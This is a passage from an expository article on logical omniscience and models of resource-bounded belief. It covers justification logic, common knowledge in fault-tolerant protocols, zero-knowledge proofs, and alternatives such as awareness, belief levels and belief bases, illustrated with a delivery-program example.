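The result depends on their being different, which most complexity theorists believe they are. For the stronger test, Artemov and Kuznets need only the weaker assumption that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, does not equal NP. If the logic passed that test, a computer could recognise tautologies in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

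The test is harder to apply to the logic that modellers usually adopt for belief. That logic implies that an agent believes "if I believe *p*, then *p* is true", although the agent may be wrong about *p*. The assertion that the agent believes this sentence is therefore valid, but the sentence itself is not, so it has no proof to measure. Artemov and Kuznets suggest looking for the proof in the corresponding logic of knowledge.

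### Writing out the reasons

Justification logic replaces □*F* with *t*:*F*, which means that *t* is a justification for *F*. Its main rule is that if *s* justifies "if *F* then *G*" and *t* justifies *F*, then the combined reason *s*·*t* justifies *G*.

Suppose *a* justifies *F*, *b* justifies "if *F* then *G*", and *c* justifies "if *G* then *H*". Then *b*·*a* justifies *G*, and *c*·(*b*·*a*) justifies *H*. A reader can recover the whole proof of *H* by working through the last expression from the inside out. A proof with a thousand such steps needs a much longer expression, so the assertion containing it grows with the proof, and a polynomial in the assertion's length can bound the proof's length.

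The simplest reasons are constants, which stand for axioms, and someone has to specify which ones. If a constant could stand for infinitely many axioms, a short assertion might hide unlimited information. Artemov and Kuznets show that justification logics pass the stronger test if each assertion lists which axioms its constants stand for, or if each constant stands for axioms of only one form. If a constant may stand for axioms of several forms, they show only that the logic passes the weaker test, because a machine may have to guess which form is intended. Each result holds for a suitably chosen proof system.

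They also examined how much of the reasoning an assertion has to include. The failures in the table rest on the assumption that NP and coNP are different.

| What the assertion says about *F* | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent knows it | Fails both tests |
| The agent can come to know it by some course of reasoning | Fails both tests |
| The agent can come to know it in *n* steps | Passes the weaker test, if the length of a proof is the number of formulas in it |
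| The same, with how the steps fit together | Passes the weaker test, counting every symbol |
| The same, with the form of each axiom used | Passes the stronger test |

Duc's operator ⟨F⟩ belongs in the second row because it adds the same few symbols however long the reasoning would take. In the third row, the number of steps has to count at full value, so "in a million steps" adds a million to the length of the assertion rather than seven digits. How length is measured matters because, as Artemov and Kuznets warn, giving every proof a length of 1 would make the whole question trivial.

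### What a pass says about the student

Artemov and Kuznets identify an agent with the inference system it uses, so the test applies to a theory rather than to the state of any particular agent. A theory can therefore pass and still be no help with the student's exam. Passing the stronger test guarantees a quick route from *t*:*F* to a proof, which is like showing that she could follow the worked solutions. But in the exam she is given only *F*, and Artemov and Kuznets acknowledge that finding a suitable *t* from *F* alone may be infeasible.

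A theory that fails can still be right about some agents. Ordinary modal logic fails, but it correctly describes Jill and her three sentences, so a modeller who only has to predict Jill has no reason to give it up.

The test also doesn't cover most predictions, because it applies only to sentences that the theory proves outright. Artemov and Kuznets leave knowledge based on extra assumptions to future work. The delivery program's belief that the five o'clock delivery will be late depends on a reading from the river, so it is not a truth of logic. The test can therefore help a modeller choose a theory, but it can't show whether the program believes *d* at a given tick.

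### Processors that have to act together

Complexity arguments are more informative when an agent has to act on what it knows by a deadline. *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge* (Moses and Tuttle 1987; journal version 1988) studies networks whose working processors must all act at the same moment. In one example, a start signal may reach any processor from outside at any time. If a working processor receives one, all the working processors must later "fire" in the same round. If no processor receives a signal, none of them may fire. Up to *t* of the *n* processors may be faulty.

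To fire together, the processors need common knowledge that a signal has arrived, meaning that all of them know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. Moses and Tuttle derived a protocol from this condition. In every round, each processor sends everything it has seen to all the others, and it fires once the arrival of a signal is common knowledge. No other protocol can fire sooner, whatever faults occur.

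Here again, a processor "knows" whatever holds in every state it can't distinguish from the actual one, however much computation it would take to work that out. The protocol is practical only if the processors can determine, between one round and the next, what is common knowledge. Whether they can depends on how processors fail.

| What a faulty processor may do | Finding out what is common knowledge |
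|---|---|
| Crash and send nothing more | Polynomial time |
| Fail to send some messages | Polynomial time |
| Fail to receive some messages | Polynomial time |
| Fail to do either, when the receiver can tell who was at fault | Polynomial time |
| Fail to do either, when the receiver can't tell | NP-hard |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The difficulty here comes from working out who is at fault. If a message from *A* to *B* goes missing and nobody can tell whose fault it was, then *A* or *B* is faulty. Suppose messages from *A* to *B*, from *B* to *C* and from *B* to *D* have all gone missing. *B* alone could be faulty, or *A*, *C* and *D* could all be. Finding the smallest set of culprits that accounts for every loss is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

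The size of that set affects when processors can fire. If the losses prove that some group contains at least *t* faulty processors, every processor outside it must be working, since there are at most *t* faults. Their messages will reach every working processor, and what they have jointly seen becomes common knowledge one round later. A processor that can't solve the blame problem in time may not recognize when it can fire.

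Moses and Tuttle prove that, for faults of the last kind, a polynomial-time protocol that always fires as early as possible exists only if P = NP. A modeller who assumes the processors have ideal knowledge may therefore predict that they will fire earlier than they can. Acting later can require much less computation. For example, polynomial-time protocols for simultaneous agreement on a value exist even when faulty processors behave maliciously. Moses and Tuttle concluded that their definition of knowledge was unsuitable for analysing what limited processors can do, and called for a theory of polynomial-time knowledge.

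### Proofs that give nothing else away

Suppose Alice sends Bob the two prime factors of a 617-digit number that he already has. If Bob were logically omniscient, he would learn nothing from her message, because the factors follow from the number. In fact, he learns factors that he could not feasibly have computed, and he can use them to decrypt messages encrypted with an RSA key based on that number.

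In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier of some claim without giving her anything else that she couldn't have computed feasibly by herself. If verifiers were omniscient, a proof that simply handed over the factors would qualify. One well-known protocol lets the prover show that he knows a square root. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 3233 and 992, and only the prover knows 65, whose square leaves a remainder of 992 when divided by 3233. A single round goes like this:

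1. The prover picks a random number, say 100. He squares it, divides by 3233 and sends the remainder, 301.
2. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads she asks for his random number, and on tails for the remainder of that number times his secret.
3. On heads he sends 100, and she checks that its square leaves 301. On tails he sends 34, and she checks that 34² and 301 × 992 leave the same remainder. Both leave 1156.

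An impostor can prepare for either question but not for both, so he has an even chance of passing one round and less than one chance in a million of passing twenty. The verifier doesn't learn the secret, because she could have produced records of such rounds herself by choosing the answer first and working backwards. She could find 65 by trial and error, so real applications use much longer numbers. *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, by Feige, Fiat and Shamir, describes a scheme in which people identify themselves by demonstrating knowledge. The scheme is secure if factoring is difficult, so it would give no protection against a logically omniscient impostor, who would know the factors.

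Fischer and Zuck describe what the prover knows by defining knowledge relative to a program. The program takes as input only what the agent has seen, runs in polynomial time, and outputs either a correct value or a question mark. The agent knows the value relative to that program if the program outputs it. For the prover, a suitable program squares the number in his private memory and outputs that number if the square's remainder is 992. Relative to this program, he knows the root, but this doesn't imply that he could find the root of any other number. The definition resembles algorithmic knowledge but explicitly limits running time.

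Fischer and Zuck could state in these terms what the verifier has learnt by the end, but not yet that she has learnt nothing else. That would take a language able to express every important fact she might have picked up. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, defined interactive proofs using a notion they called practical knowledge, but they also left open which formula about knowledge is true exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009) supplied such a formula in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, along with versions for related kinds of proof.

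### Easy cases of hard problems

If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but most cases may still be easy. The hardness proof for the firing processors uses patterns of lost messages built to encode difficult vertex-cover problems, and a real network might seldom produce such patterns. The proof also lets the number of faults grow with the network, and Moses and Tuttle say that it doesn't apply when the number is fixed. In a network of 100 processors with at most three faulty ones, there are only 166,751 possible sets of faulty processors, and a computer can try them all.

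Factoring has easy cases too. The square root of 3233 is just under 57, and 57² is 3249, which exceeds 3233 by 16, or 4². So 3233 equals 57² − 4², which factors as (57 − 4) × (57 + 4), or 53 × 61. The same method immediately splits a 617-digit number whose two prime factors differ by less than 10¹⁵⁰. If a careless designer had chosen such primes, a modeller who said the eavesdropper couldn't know them because factoring is hard would be wrong.

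Cryptographers need the numbers their method typically produces to be hard to factor, which is a stronger requirement than that some hard-to-factor numbers exist. P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to establish even the weaker claim, since nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard.

The same caution applies to the reader facing a valid formula forty lines long. Ordinary modal logic fails Artemov and Kuznets's test because, for any polynomial, some valid formula has no proof within the limit it sets. But the forty-line formula may have the form "*X* or not *X*", where *X* takes up twenty lines, and the reader may see that at a glance.

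Chess poses another difficulty because complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of the input, and the board always has 64 squares. A complete table of best moves would be finite, and looking up a move in it might be quick, but perfect play is out of reach because building the table would take too much work. For one game, or one number, the modeller has to estimate the actual work, as in the count of 10³⁰⁵ primes.

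### Feasible reasoning that the agent hasn't done

An agent may not have reached a conclusion that it could feasibly compute, as the delivery program's reply at tick 1 showed. A polynomial-time method can also be very slow. On an input of a million symbols, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 32 years at a billion steps a second.

Suppose a chess player can force checkmate in two moves. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 27,000 sequences of her move, the reply and her next move. A computer can check them all almost instantly. A good club player with ten minutes on her clock will probably find the mate, but with four seconds left she may well miss it. The position is the same in both cases, so the complexity of chess can't explain the difference. To predict whether she will find the mate, a modeller needs to know how much time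 she has and how fast she thinks. Predicting exactly when she will find it also requires a model of her reasoning at each time step.

Pass (2006), in *A precise computational approach to knowledge*, found a similar weakness in the standard definition of zero knowledge, which compares what a player gains with everything he could compute in polynomial time. By that definition, a one-second conversation can count as giving a verifier nothing even if she would have needed years to produce the same result alone. Pass proposed a stricter definition, which compares the gain with the computation players actually carry out.

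## Choosing a weaker assumption when the test fails

A modeller who finds that logical omniscience gives her wrong answers can still derive an agent's beliefs from a weaker assumption. Logicians have proposed many, each of which keeps some closure and drops the rest. To choose between them, she needs to know which false ascriptions each one removes, which it leaves, and what it requires her to find out about the agent. She also has to avoid dropping inferences that the agent does make, because she will then miss some of its beliefs. It is easiest to start with the proposals that keep the most closure.

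### Weakening the logic

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) keeps classical logic for implicit belief and bases explicit belief on situations, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither.

With this replacement, the agent no longer has to believe every tautology, because a situation that settles nothing about the weather doesn't make "it is raining or it is not raining" true. An agent with contradictory beliefs, such as the one with a thermometer in the sun and another in the shade, also no longer has to believe everything. The replacement is easy to use because the modeller needs no information about how the agent reasons.

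As Vardi objected, though, the agent is still a perfect reasoner in relevance logic. If she believes that the river is above 3 metres, she must also believe that the river is above 3 metres or it is Tuesday, yet she may never infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". This is the wrong way round for people, who make the second inference all the time and seldom think of the first.

In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper give an example that no weaker logic can model correctly. A program that generates proofs in classical logic reasons classically, and it falls short of omniscience only because its computing power is limited. A modeller who describes it as a perfect reasoner in some other logic has misidentified its limitation.

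### Limiting the vocabulary

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, kept classical logic but added a filter, so that an agent explicitly believes exactly those of her implicit beliefs that she is aware of. The modeller lists the sentences the agent is aware of in each world and can remove any derived belief by leaving it off the list, so the mistakes that remain depend on how the modeller draws up the list. Economists usually decide which basic propositions the agent has thought of, and count her as aware of exactly the sentences built from those. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that such a model is no harder to construct than an ordinary possible-worlds model. It works well for a shopkeeper who has never heard of a new tax and so has no beliefs about it. But it doesn't help with the logic student, who understands every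 symbol on her exam paper. She is still logically omniscient within her vocabulary, so the model still predicts that she will score twenty out of twenty.

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* applies a similar idea to topics, using an example adapted from Stalnaker. William III, who ruled England in the 1690s, could consider whether England could avoid war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and England either can or can't avoid nuclear war with France." If belief is truth in every accessible world, he must have the same attitude to both. In the 2026 logic, an agent is ignorant whether *p* is true if she does not grasp the topic of *p*, or if *p* is true in some of the worlds she leaves open and false in others.

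This is a reason to use a topic-based model for predicting how an agent will respond to new information. News from France could have settled whether William expected a war, but it could not have given him a view on nuclear war without explaining what that was. In such a model, though, the agent is still logically omniscient about the topics she grasps.

The modeller could instead remove a theorem from the awareness list if the student hasn't worked it out. Jago asks what the possible worlds would then contribute. They supply every consequence of the student's beliefs, so only the list can exclude the consequences the student hasn't reached. The modeller therefore needs some other way to find out which conclusions the student has reached, and she could use that method to define belief directly.

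### Using the agent's own rules or program

Konolige's deduction model (*A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*) defines belief without possible worlds. The modeller writes down a starting set of sentences and the agent's rules of inference, then ascribes to the agent a belief in every sentence the rules derive from that set. The rules must be sound, but they can be incomplete, so that some valid conclusions can't be derived.

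The model removes every consequence for which the agent has no rule. But it does not represent time, so it ascribes *d*, the belief that the five o'clock delivery will be late, as soon as the delivery program believes *a*. It also requires a complete set of starting beliefs. If the modeller overlooks one sentence in the agent's memory, she may wrongly predict that the agent will never reach a conclusion that depends on it.

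Halpern and Pucella treat the deduction model as a special case of algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows *p* if its algorithm answers "Yes" when queried about *p*. The algorithm doesn't have to be sound or consist of inference rules. Algorithmic knowledge is useful when the modeller knows what an agent can do but would find it awkward to express that as a logic.

The main example is an eavesdropper as described by Dolev and Yao in 1983. He can split a message into its parts, and he can decrypt a message if he has the right key, but he has no other way to break a code. Suppose he has key 1 and intercepts two messages. One contains key 2, encrypted with key 1, and the other contains a delivery address, encrypted with key 2. To check whether he has the address, the algorithm searches for a derivation. It uses key 1 to get key 2, uses key 2 to get the address, and returns "Yes". Without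 key 1, it would find that he has neither key 2 nor the address. A logically omniscient eavesdropper would know the contents of both messages with or without key 1, if those contents follow from what he has seen.

The prediction is accurate only if the algorithm captures what the agent can work out. In Dolev and Yao's model, an eavesdropper can't break a cipher even when the public number is 3233, which anyone with a calculator can factor in a minute. For ciphers with short keys, the model therefore leaves out beliefs that a real eavesdropper will have.

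### Counting case splits

Sometimes the modeller doesn't know the agent's program but has some idea how hard it will think. Gerhard Lakemeyer, Levesque and others have developed belief levels for this purpose. In the version that Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, propose, effort means reasoning by cases:

- Level 0 contains what the agent has learned and some easy consequences. For example, an agent that has learned "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*" concludes *q*.
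- To reach level *k* + 1, the agent picks a basic proposition, supposes first that it is true and then that it is false, and accepts whatever it can conclude at level *k* in both cases.

*The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* gives a simple example. An agent knows that Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, that Frank is rich if Frank is her father, and that Fred is rich if Fred is her father. It follows that Frank or Fred is rich. This conclusion isn't among the agent's level 0 beliefs, because the agent doesn't know which man to reason about, but it is among the level 1 beliefs, because it holds whichever man is the father.

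Low levels remove conclusions that need many nested suppositions, but they leave chains of simple steps of any length. If the delivery program's rules are among its beliefs, then *b*, *c* and *d* are all in level 0, since each new fact leads directly to the next. The same would be true of a chain of a thousand such rules. But if an agent has learned "*p* or *q*" and "if *p* or *q*, then *r*", then *r* is not in level 0, even though it is a single step away. The agent reaches *r* at level 1, by supposing that *p* is true and concluding *r*, then supposing that *p* is false and concluding *q* and then *r*. Levels therefore suit an agent that follows chains easily but has trouble reasoning by cases, rather than one that is simply slow.

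They also ascribe too many beliefs to agents that never reason by cases. Suppose the delivery program is told that either the bridge or the tunnel is closed, and it has a rule for each closure that infers a late delivery. Level 1 includes a lateness warning, but a program that applies rules only to plain facts will never issue it.

Every classical consequence of a finite body of information appears at some level. This is a drawback if the information is contradictory because, as Klassen and colleagues acknowledge, their agents can then eventually derive anything.

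If the level is fixed, a computer can check in polynomial time whether a conclusion is in it. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* proves that if the level is part of the problem, the check is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The same check for unlimited classical reasoning is in coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is easier. Limiting an agent's reasoning can make it harder to work out what the agent believes, because an agent with a limited number of case splits has to find the best way to use them. In practice the modeller can stay at low levels, which were enough for most of the reasoning in experiments with Sudoku and Minesweeper.

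### Why trivial inferences bring omniscience back

Hintikka addressed the problem in 1975 by keeping his definition of belief and letting agents leave open impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic. Someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic but doubts a theorem leaves open an impossible world where the axioms are true and the theorem is false.

The modeller then has to decide which logical rules, if any, these impossible worlds must obey. If they don't have to obey any, an agent can believe "*p* and *q*" without believing *p*, and the model no longer predicts even the simplest inferences. If they have to obey a weaker logic, the agent is omniscient in that logic. A natural compromise is to require only that they respect trivial inferences, so that the agent believes whatever follows trivially from her beliefs but may miss other consequences.

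Bjerring and Skipper show that there is no such compromise, using an argument Bjerring first published in 2013. Suppose an agent believes *p*₁ and the 99 conditionals "if *p*₁ then *p*₂", "if *p*₂ then *p*₃" and so on up to "if *p*₉₉ then *p*₁₀₀". Suppose also a single use of modus ponens is trivial for her, and she believes every trivial consequence of her beliefs.

1. *p*₂ follows trivially from *p*₁ and the first conditional, so she believes *p*₂.
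2. *p*₃ follows trivially from *p*₂, which she now believes, and the second conditional. So she believes *p*₃.
3. Repeating this step 97 more times shows that she believes *p*₁₀₀.

Every proof is a sequence of small steps. If each step is trivial, and an agent believes whatever follows trivially from her beliefs, then she believes the conclusion of every proof her rules allow, however long. If her rules are complete for classical logic, she is logically omniscient. The argument doesn't rely on worlds, so it applies to any model of belief. An agent who isn't omniscient in her own logic must therefore fail to believe something that follows trivially from what she believes.

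This seems to make her irrational, or at least dim. Jago later responded that there is never a determinate fact about which trivial consequence an agent is missing. Bjerring and Skipper reply with a counterexample, an agent that has the beliefs in the chain and can use modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is *p*₂, so *p*₂ must be the one it is missing.

They argue that a competent agent doesn't need to believe every trivial consequence already, as long as she can infer it when she needs it. They write ⟨*n*⟩ for "after some *n* steps of reasoning", and prove a replacement for closure:

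> If *q* follows from the agent's beliefs in *n* steps of her reasoning, then ⟨*n*⟩ (the agent believes *q*).

Duc's operator ⟨F⟩ meant only that some course of reasoning would lead to *q*. Specifying the number of steps makes the statement much more informative, and step counts can be added. If an agent can come to believe *p* in one step and "if *p* then *q*" in two, she can come to believe *q* in at most four, because modus ponens takes one more.

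This also explains why an agent may answer "yes" every time when a modeller asks about each trivial consequence in turn, although we know it didn't believe all of them beforehand. Each question prompts the agent to make the inference, so a right answer is evidence of what the agent believes after the question, not before it. People seem to recognise this in their own case. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) observe that most people who can say whether 97 is prime have to think about it first, and that the longer they take, the less likely they are to claim that they knew all along.

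The dynamic reply removes the conflict between competence and limited reasoning, but it identifies only the conclusions the agent can reach. Bjerring and Skipper also define an operator for what the agent will believe whichever *n* reasoning steps she takes, but it adds nothing to her present beliefs, since she could spend all *n* steps inferring things she already believes. To predict which conclusions she will draw, the modeller still needs to know her reasoning strategy.

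### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

A modeller can escape the argument about trivial inferences by counting steps from a fixed starting point. Jago starts from an agent's judgements and the ordinary truths she has picked up from experience, and puts these minimal beliefs at the root of a tree. Each branch adds one sentence at a time, using one of the agent's rules. The modeller then chooses the smallest depth δ that makes sense of the agent's behaviour and ascribes to her the sentences found at that depth. If the rules are purely deductive, these include everything found at shallower depths.

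With δ = 1, the agent with the chain of conditionals believes *p*₂ but not *p*₃, although *p*₃ follows trivially from *p*₂. Jago admits that this sounds odd and compares it to a row of colour patches running from red to orange. Neighbouring patches look almost the same, so any boundary between red and orange seems artificial, but the two ends clearly differ. A modeller who has a particular prediction to make may still have good reason to set a boundary.

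A depth limit of δ removes every conclusion more than δ steps away, but it keeps conclusions that the agent could reach separately within δ steps and has no time to reach together. Jago's shop program, for example, can derive the discount on the iBook or the discount on the sunglasses within two cycles, but not both. Each discount appears at depth 2 on some branch, which is all his definition requires, so with δ = 2 the modeller ascribes both to the program.

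A single depth also assumes that the agent reasons equally far about every topic. Someone who has followed long arguments in quantum physics may have thought little about her shoes. Jago therefore places sentences in a network according to how relevant they are to each other, and ignores any branch that is too far from the topic. To explain why someone swapped her high heels for flats after checking the weather, we can include the step to "I should avoid wearing heels on icy days" and leave out branches that lead to "murder is wrong".

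The modeller therefore needs the agent's starting beliefs, its rules, a depth δ and a measure of relevance. The depth is the hardest to justify. If she chose δ to explain what the agent did yesterday, her predictions for today will be right only if the agent puts in about the same effort.

### Starting from a list

A modeller who can read an agent's memory may prefer to assume no closure. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, gives each agent a belief base, a set of sentences that need not be closed under anything. The agent explicitly believes exactly what is in the base. It considers possible every state in which everything in the base is true. It implicitly believes whatever is true in all of those states that also fit the common ground, which is the information all the agents share. If the base contains only *p* and the common ground includes "if *p* then *q*",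 the agent explicitly believes only *p* but implicitly believes both *p* and *q*.

If the modeller has copied the agent's belief base correctly, she no longer attributes to the agent any explicit belief it lacks. She can still derive the consequences of its beliefs, but they have a separate label, so they are harder to confuse with explicit beliefs. However, she needs a full list of the agent's explicit beliefs, and a new one every time they change.

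Belief bases also make some large problems manageable. De Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, consider the card game Hanabi, with four players who each hold five cards from a pack of fifty. A possible-worlds model needs about 5.5 × 10²³ states, too many to write down. They start from the players' belief bases instead and check statements about the players without building that model. They also add desires and an optional vocabulary for each agent that limits what its base can contain, much as awareness does. For a game like this, the belief bases are much smaller than the possible-worlds model, which weakens one reason for assuming omniscience, that it keeps models simple.

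A list of an agent's beliefs doesn't show what the agent will believe next. Timed logics derive the beliefs at each time step from those at the step before. *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016) instead treats each inference as a mental operation. An agent has explicit beliefs in working memory and background knowledge in long-term memory. It can perceive something, forget something, join two beliefs into a conjunction, or use background knowledge to infer one belief from another.

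In their example, two robots called Anne and Bob look after someone who signals with a coloured light. Red means the person needs help, and green means the person is resting. Anne knows the whole code, but Bob knows only what red means. If both see a green light and try to infer that the person is resting, Anne comes to believe it and Bob doesn't. Anne doesn't believe it either until she makes this inference.

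But this logic represents each belief by the set of worlds where it is true, among those that fit the agent's background knowledge, so logically equivalent beliefs are still the same belief. In Anne's case, "the light is red or it isn't" and "if the light is green, the person is resting" are both true in all of those worlds, so they also count as the same belief. As soon as she explicitly believes the tautology, she explicitly believes everything in her background knowledge, without retrieving any of it. A modeller who wants to track each inference needs to record beliefs as sentences.

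In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) object that a purely sentence-based account allows someone to know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late. They think no inference is needed to get from the first to the second, because being late is part of being horrendously late. On their view, knowing something includes knowing its parts, so knowing "*p* and *q*" includes knowing *p*. That seems right for people, and a modeller can build it into her translation, as she can with the order of conjuncts.

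Hawke and colleagues also describe a case in which an inference leads someone to give up a belief. Beth knows Theorem 1 from her tutor, and her professor has mistakenly told her that Theorem 2 is true. She then proves that the two theorems are inconsistent. Theorem 1 and this result imply that Theorem 2 is false, so a model in which reasoning only adds beliefs allows her to conclude that. Instead, she realises that her tutor may be wrong and stops believing Theorem 1. The deduction model, belief levels and the dynamic reply would all fail to predict this, whatever the limit on the number of steps.

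### One question for four models

The delivery program starts with *a* in memory and derives *b*, *c* and *d* at ticks 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a modeller reads its memory at tick 0 and asks when it will believe *d*. For the models that don't represent rules separately, she adds the program's three rules to its beliefs as if-then sentences.

| Model | Tick 0 | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
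| Levesque's explicit belief | No | No | No | No |
| Belief levels, at any level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jago's model with δ = 2 | No | No | No | No |
| Sentences with one inference per tick | No | No | No | Yes |
| What the program believes | No | No | No | Yes |

In Levesque's logic, *b* never follows from *a*, so its predictions are right until tick 3 and wrong from then on. With belief levels, the predictions are wrong before tick 3 and right afterwards. If the modeller only needs to know what the program believes a minute later, she can safely use belief levels, but Levesque's logic will give her the wrong answer.

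With δ = 3, Jago's model would give the answer "yes" at every tick. No fixed depth gives the right answer at every tick, because δ limits how far the agent reasons and the program gets one step further each tick. The modeller could set δ to the number of ticks elapsed, but she would then be using it to measure time.

The model with explicit inferences is right at every tick, but only because the modeller knew the order in which the rules fire.

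The right answers would also change if the program worked differently. Suppose it fired its rules only when a customer asked about the delivery, and ran all of them before replying. Its memory at tick 0 would contain only *a*, but it would reply that the delivery will be late. Someone could use algorithmic knowledge or belief levels to predict the reply correctly from the start.

### Equally expressive models for different jobs

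Halpern and Pucella explain why the range of agents an approach can describe does little to settle whether a modeller should choose it. They compare sentence lists, awareness, algorithmic knowledge and impossible worlds. They begin with a known result, proved by short constructions, that for any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences.

- For a sentence list, write down the set.
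- For awareness, let the agent leave open no worlds at all. She then implicitly believes everything, and an awareness list containing only the chosen sentences removes the rest.
- For algorithmic knowledge, use an algorithm that answers "Yes" to those sentences and to nothing else.
- For impossible worlds, let the agent leave open a single world in which exactly those sentences are true.

The modeller could use any of these approaches to describe the delivery program at tick 1, when it believes *a* and *b*, but she would have to know what it believed before she could build the model. The theorem is about which beliefs an approach can describe, while a forecaster needs an approach that can predict beliefs she hasn't observed.

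The approaches also stop being equivalent if awareness models must have the agent leave open at least one logically possible world. An awareness model then can't describe someone who believes both *p* and "not *p*", because no possible world makes both true. An impossible-worlds model can, if all the worlds the agent leaves open can be impossible. Probability adds another difference, because awareness models force logically equivalent sentences to have the same probability and impossible-worlds models don't.

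Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing according to why the agent isn't omniscient. If the agent has never thought of some possibility, they favour awareness based on vocabulary. If it lacks computing power and the modeller knows its algorithm, algorithmic knowledge is the natural choice. But the modeller often doesn't know the algorithm. Suppose Alice wants to know only whether Eve has decrypted a message, and has no idea what method Eve uses. Alice can use an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message in some worlds and not in others, and assign a probability to each set of worlds. An algorithmic model would require her to guess details of Eve's method that don't affect her question.

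Impossible worlds suit an agent who is mistaken about what is possible. Suppose a certain large number is prime, but Alice doesn't know whether it is. An awareness model can describe this with one world, where the number is prime and Alice is unaware of the fact, but this leaves out her uncertainty because there is no world where the number is composite. If she is deciding whether to pay for a primality test, her choice depends on both possibilities, so the model has to include the composite case as an impossible world.

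The usual difficulty with impossible worlds is deciding which ones to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest generating them from the agent's own rough description of the situation. If Alice wants to know which of three numbers are prime, the modeller starts with eight worlds, one for each way of labelling the numbers prime or composite. Seven of them are impossible, but Alice can't tell which. Once she works out that the first number is prime, four worlds remain.

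The same method works for rules that someone has written without noticing a conflict. In another of their examples, one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female members of faculty to do so. A user who pictures every combination of student, faculty and female will include a woman who is both a student and a member of faculty. The rules both permit and forbid her to play, so a world containing her is impossible, but the user will keep treating it as possible until the user looks at that case.

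## When agents ascribe beliefs to one another

The modellers in the earlier sections had plenty of time, and many could read the agent's memory or program. An agent that predicts another agent usually has neither advantage. Suppose the delivery company runs one program at its north depot and another at its south depot, and wants the north program to send a message only when the south program lacks the information. The north program has to work out what the south program believes with little memory, between other jobs, and without seeing inside the other machine. If it assumes that the south program is logically omniscient, it will never send anything that follows from what the south program already believes.

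### Agents with sentences about each other

Nguyen (2011), in *Reasoning about Resource-bounded Multi-agent Systems*, models agents with limits like these. Each agent has a memory with a fixed number of places, each holding one sentence of any length. The agent also has a knowledge base too large to fit into its memory. At each tick, it can read a sentence from its knowledge base into memory, apply an inference rule to sentences in memory, copy a sentence from another agent's memory, or do nothing. If the memory is full, a new sentence overwrites an old one. The agent believes whatever is in its memory at each tick.

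In Nguyen's main example, two agents share a knowledge base from which a sentence *C* follows by way of two intermediate results. If each agent has two places in memory, neither can derive *C* alone, because storing the first intermediate result leaves one free place and deriving the second takes two. If they can communicate, each derives one intermediate result, and the first agent copies the second's and reaches *C* at tick 9. With three places, one agent can derive *C* alone, but it needs 13 ticks. Someone who assumed closure would make the same prediction in all three cases, because *C* follows from the same knowledge base in each.

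The modeller lets agents ascribe beliefs to one another by allowing sentences such as "agent 2 believes *p*" in agent 1's memory. Alechina and colleagues built a model in which agents reason about each other. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) describes this model as limiting how many sentences an agent can believe at once, how much the agents can communicate, and how deeply they can nest one belief inside another.

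With *A*(*i*, *t*) again standing for agent *i*'s beliefs at tick *t*, a natural standard of correctness is:

> Agent 1's ascriptions to agent 2 are correct at tick *t* if and only if, for every sentence "agent 2 believes *p*" in *A*(1, *t*), *p* is in *A*(2, *t*).

By this standard, leaving out one of agent 2's beliefs is not an incorrect ascription, although it can also lead to a bad prediction.

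Two theorems hold for agents with limited memory and computing power. In general, such an agent is not guaranteed to ascribe beliefs correctly to another agent, even in the limit. If it knows the other agent's reasoning strategy, however, its ascriptions will be correct in the limit. This means that agent 1 may ascribe a belief to agent 2 some ticks too early or too late, but does not keep ascribing a belief that agent 2 never comes to hold.

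### The same rules in a different order

A small example shows how the first theorem can be true of two agents that have the same facts and rules. Call the two depots' programs North and South. Each has room for two facts about the river, and each starts with *a*, that the river is above 3 metres. As before, *b* is that the bridge is under water and *c* is that the van has to take the ring road. The new fact *r* is that the river authority wants a report from each depot. Both programs have three rules:

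- From *a*, derive *b*.
- From *a*, derive *r*.
- From *b*, derive *c*.

At each tick, a program fires the first rule on its list whose premise is in memory and whose conclusion isn't. If both places in memory are full, the conclusion overwrites the older fact. North's list is in the order above, and South's swaps the last two rules.

North has two more places, which it uses for sentences about South. It knows that South received the same reading and has the same rules, and it assumes that South applies the rules in the same order as North does.

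| Tick | North believes | South believes | North ascribes to South | False ascription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a* | *a* | *a* | none |
| 1 | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | none |
| 2 | *b*, *r* | *b*, *c* | *b*, *r* | *r* |
| 3 | *r*, *c* | *b*, *c* | *r*, *c* | *r* |
| 4 | *r*, *c* | *b*, *c* | *r*, *c* | *r* |

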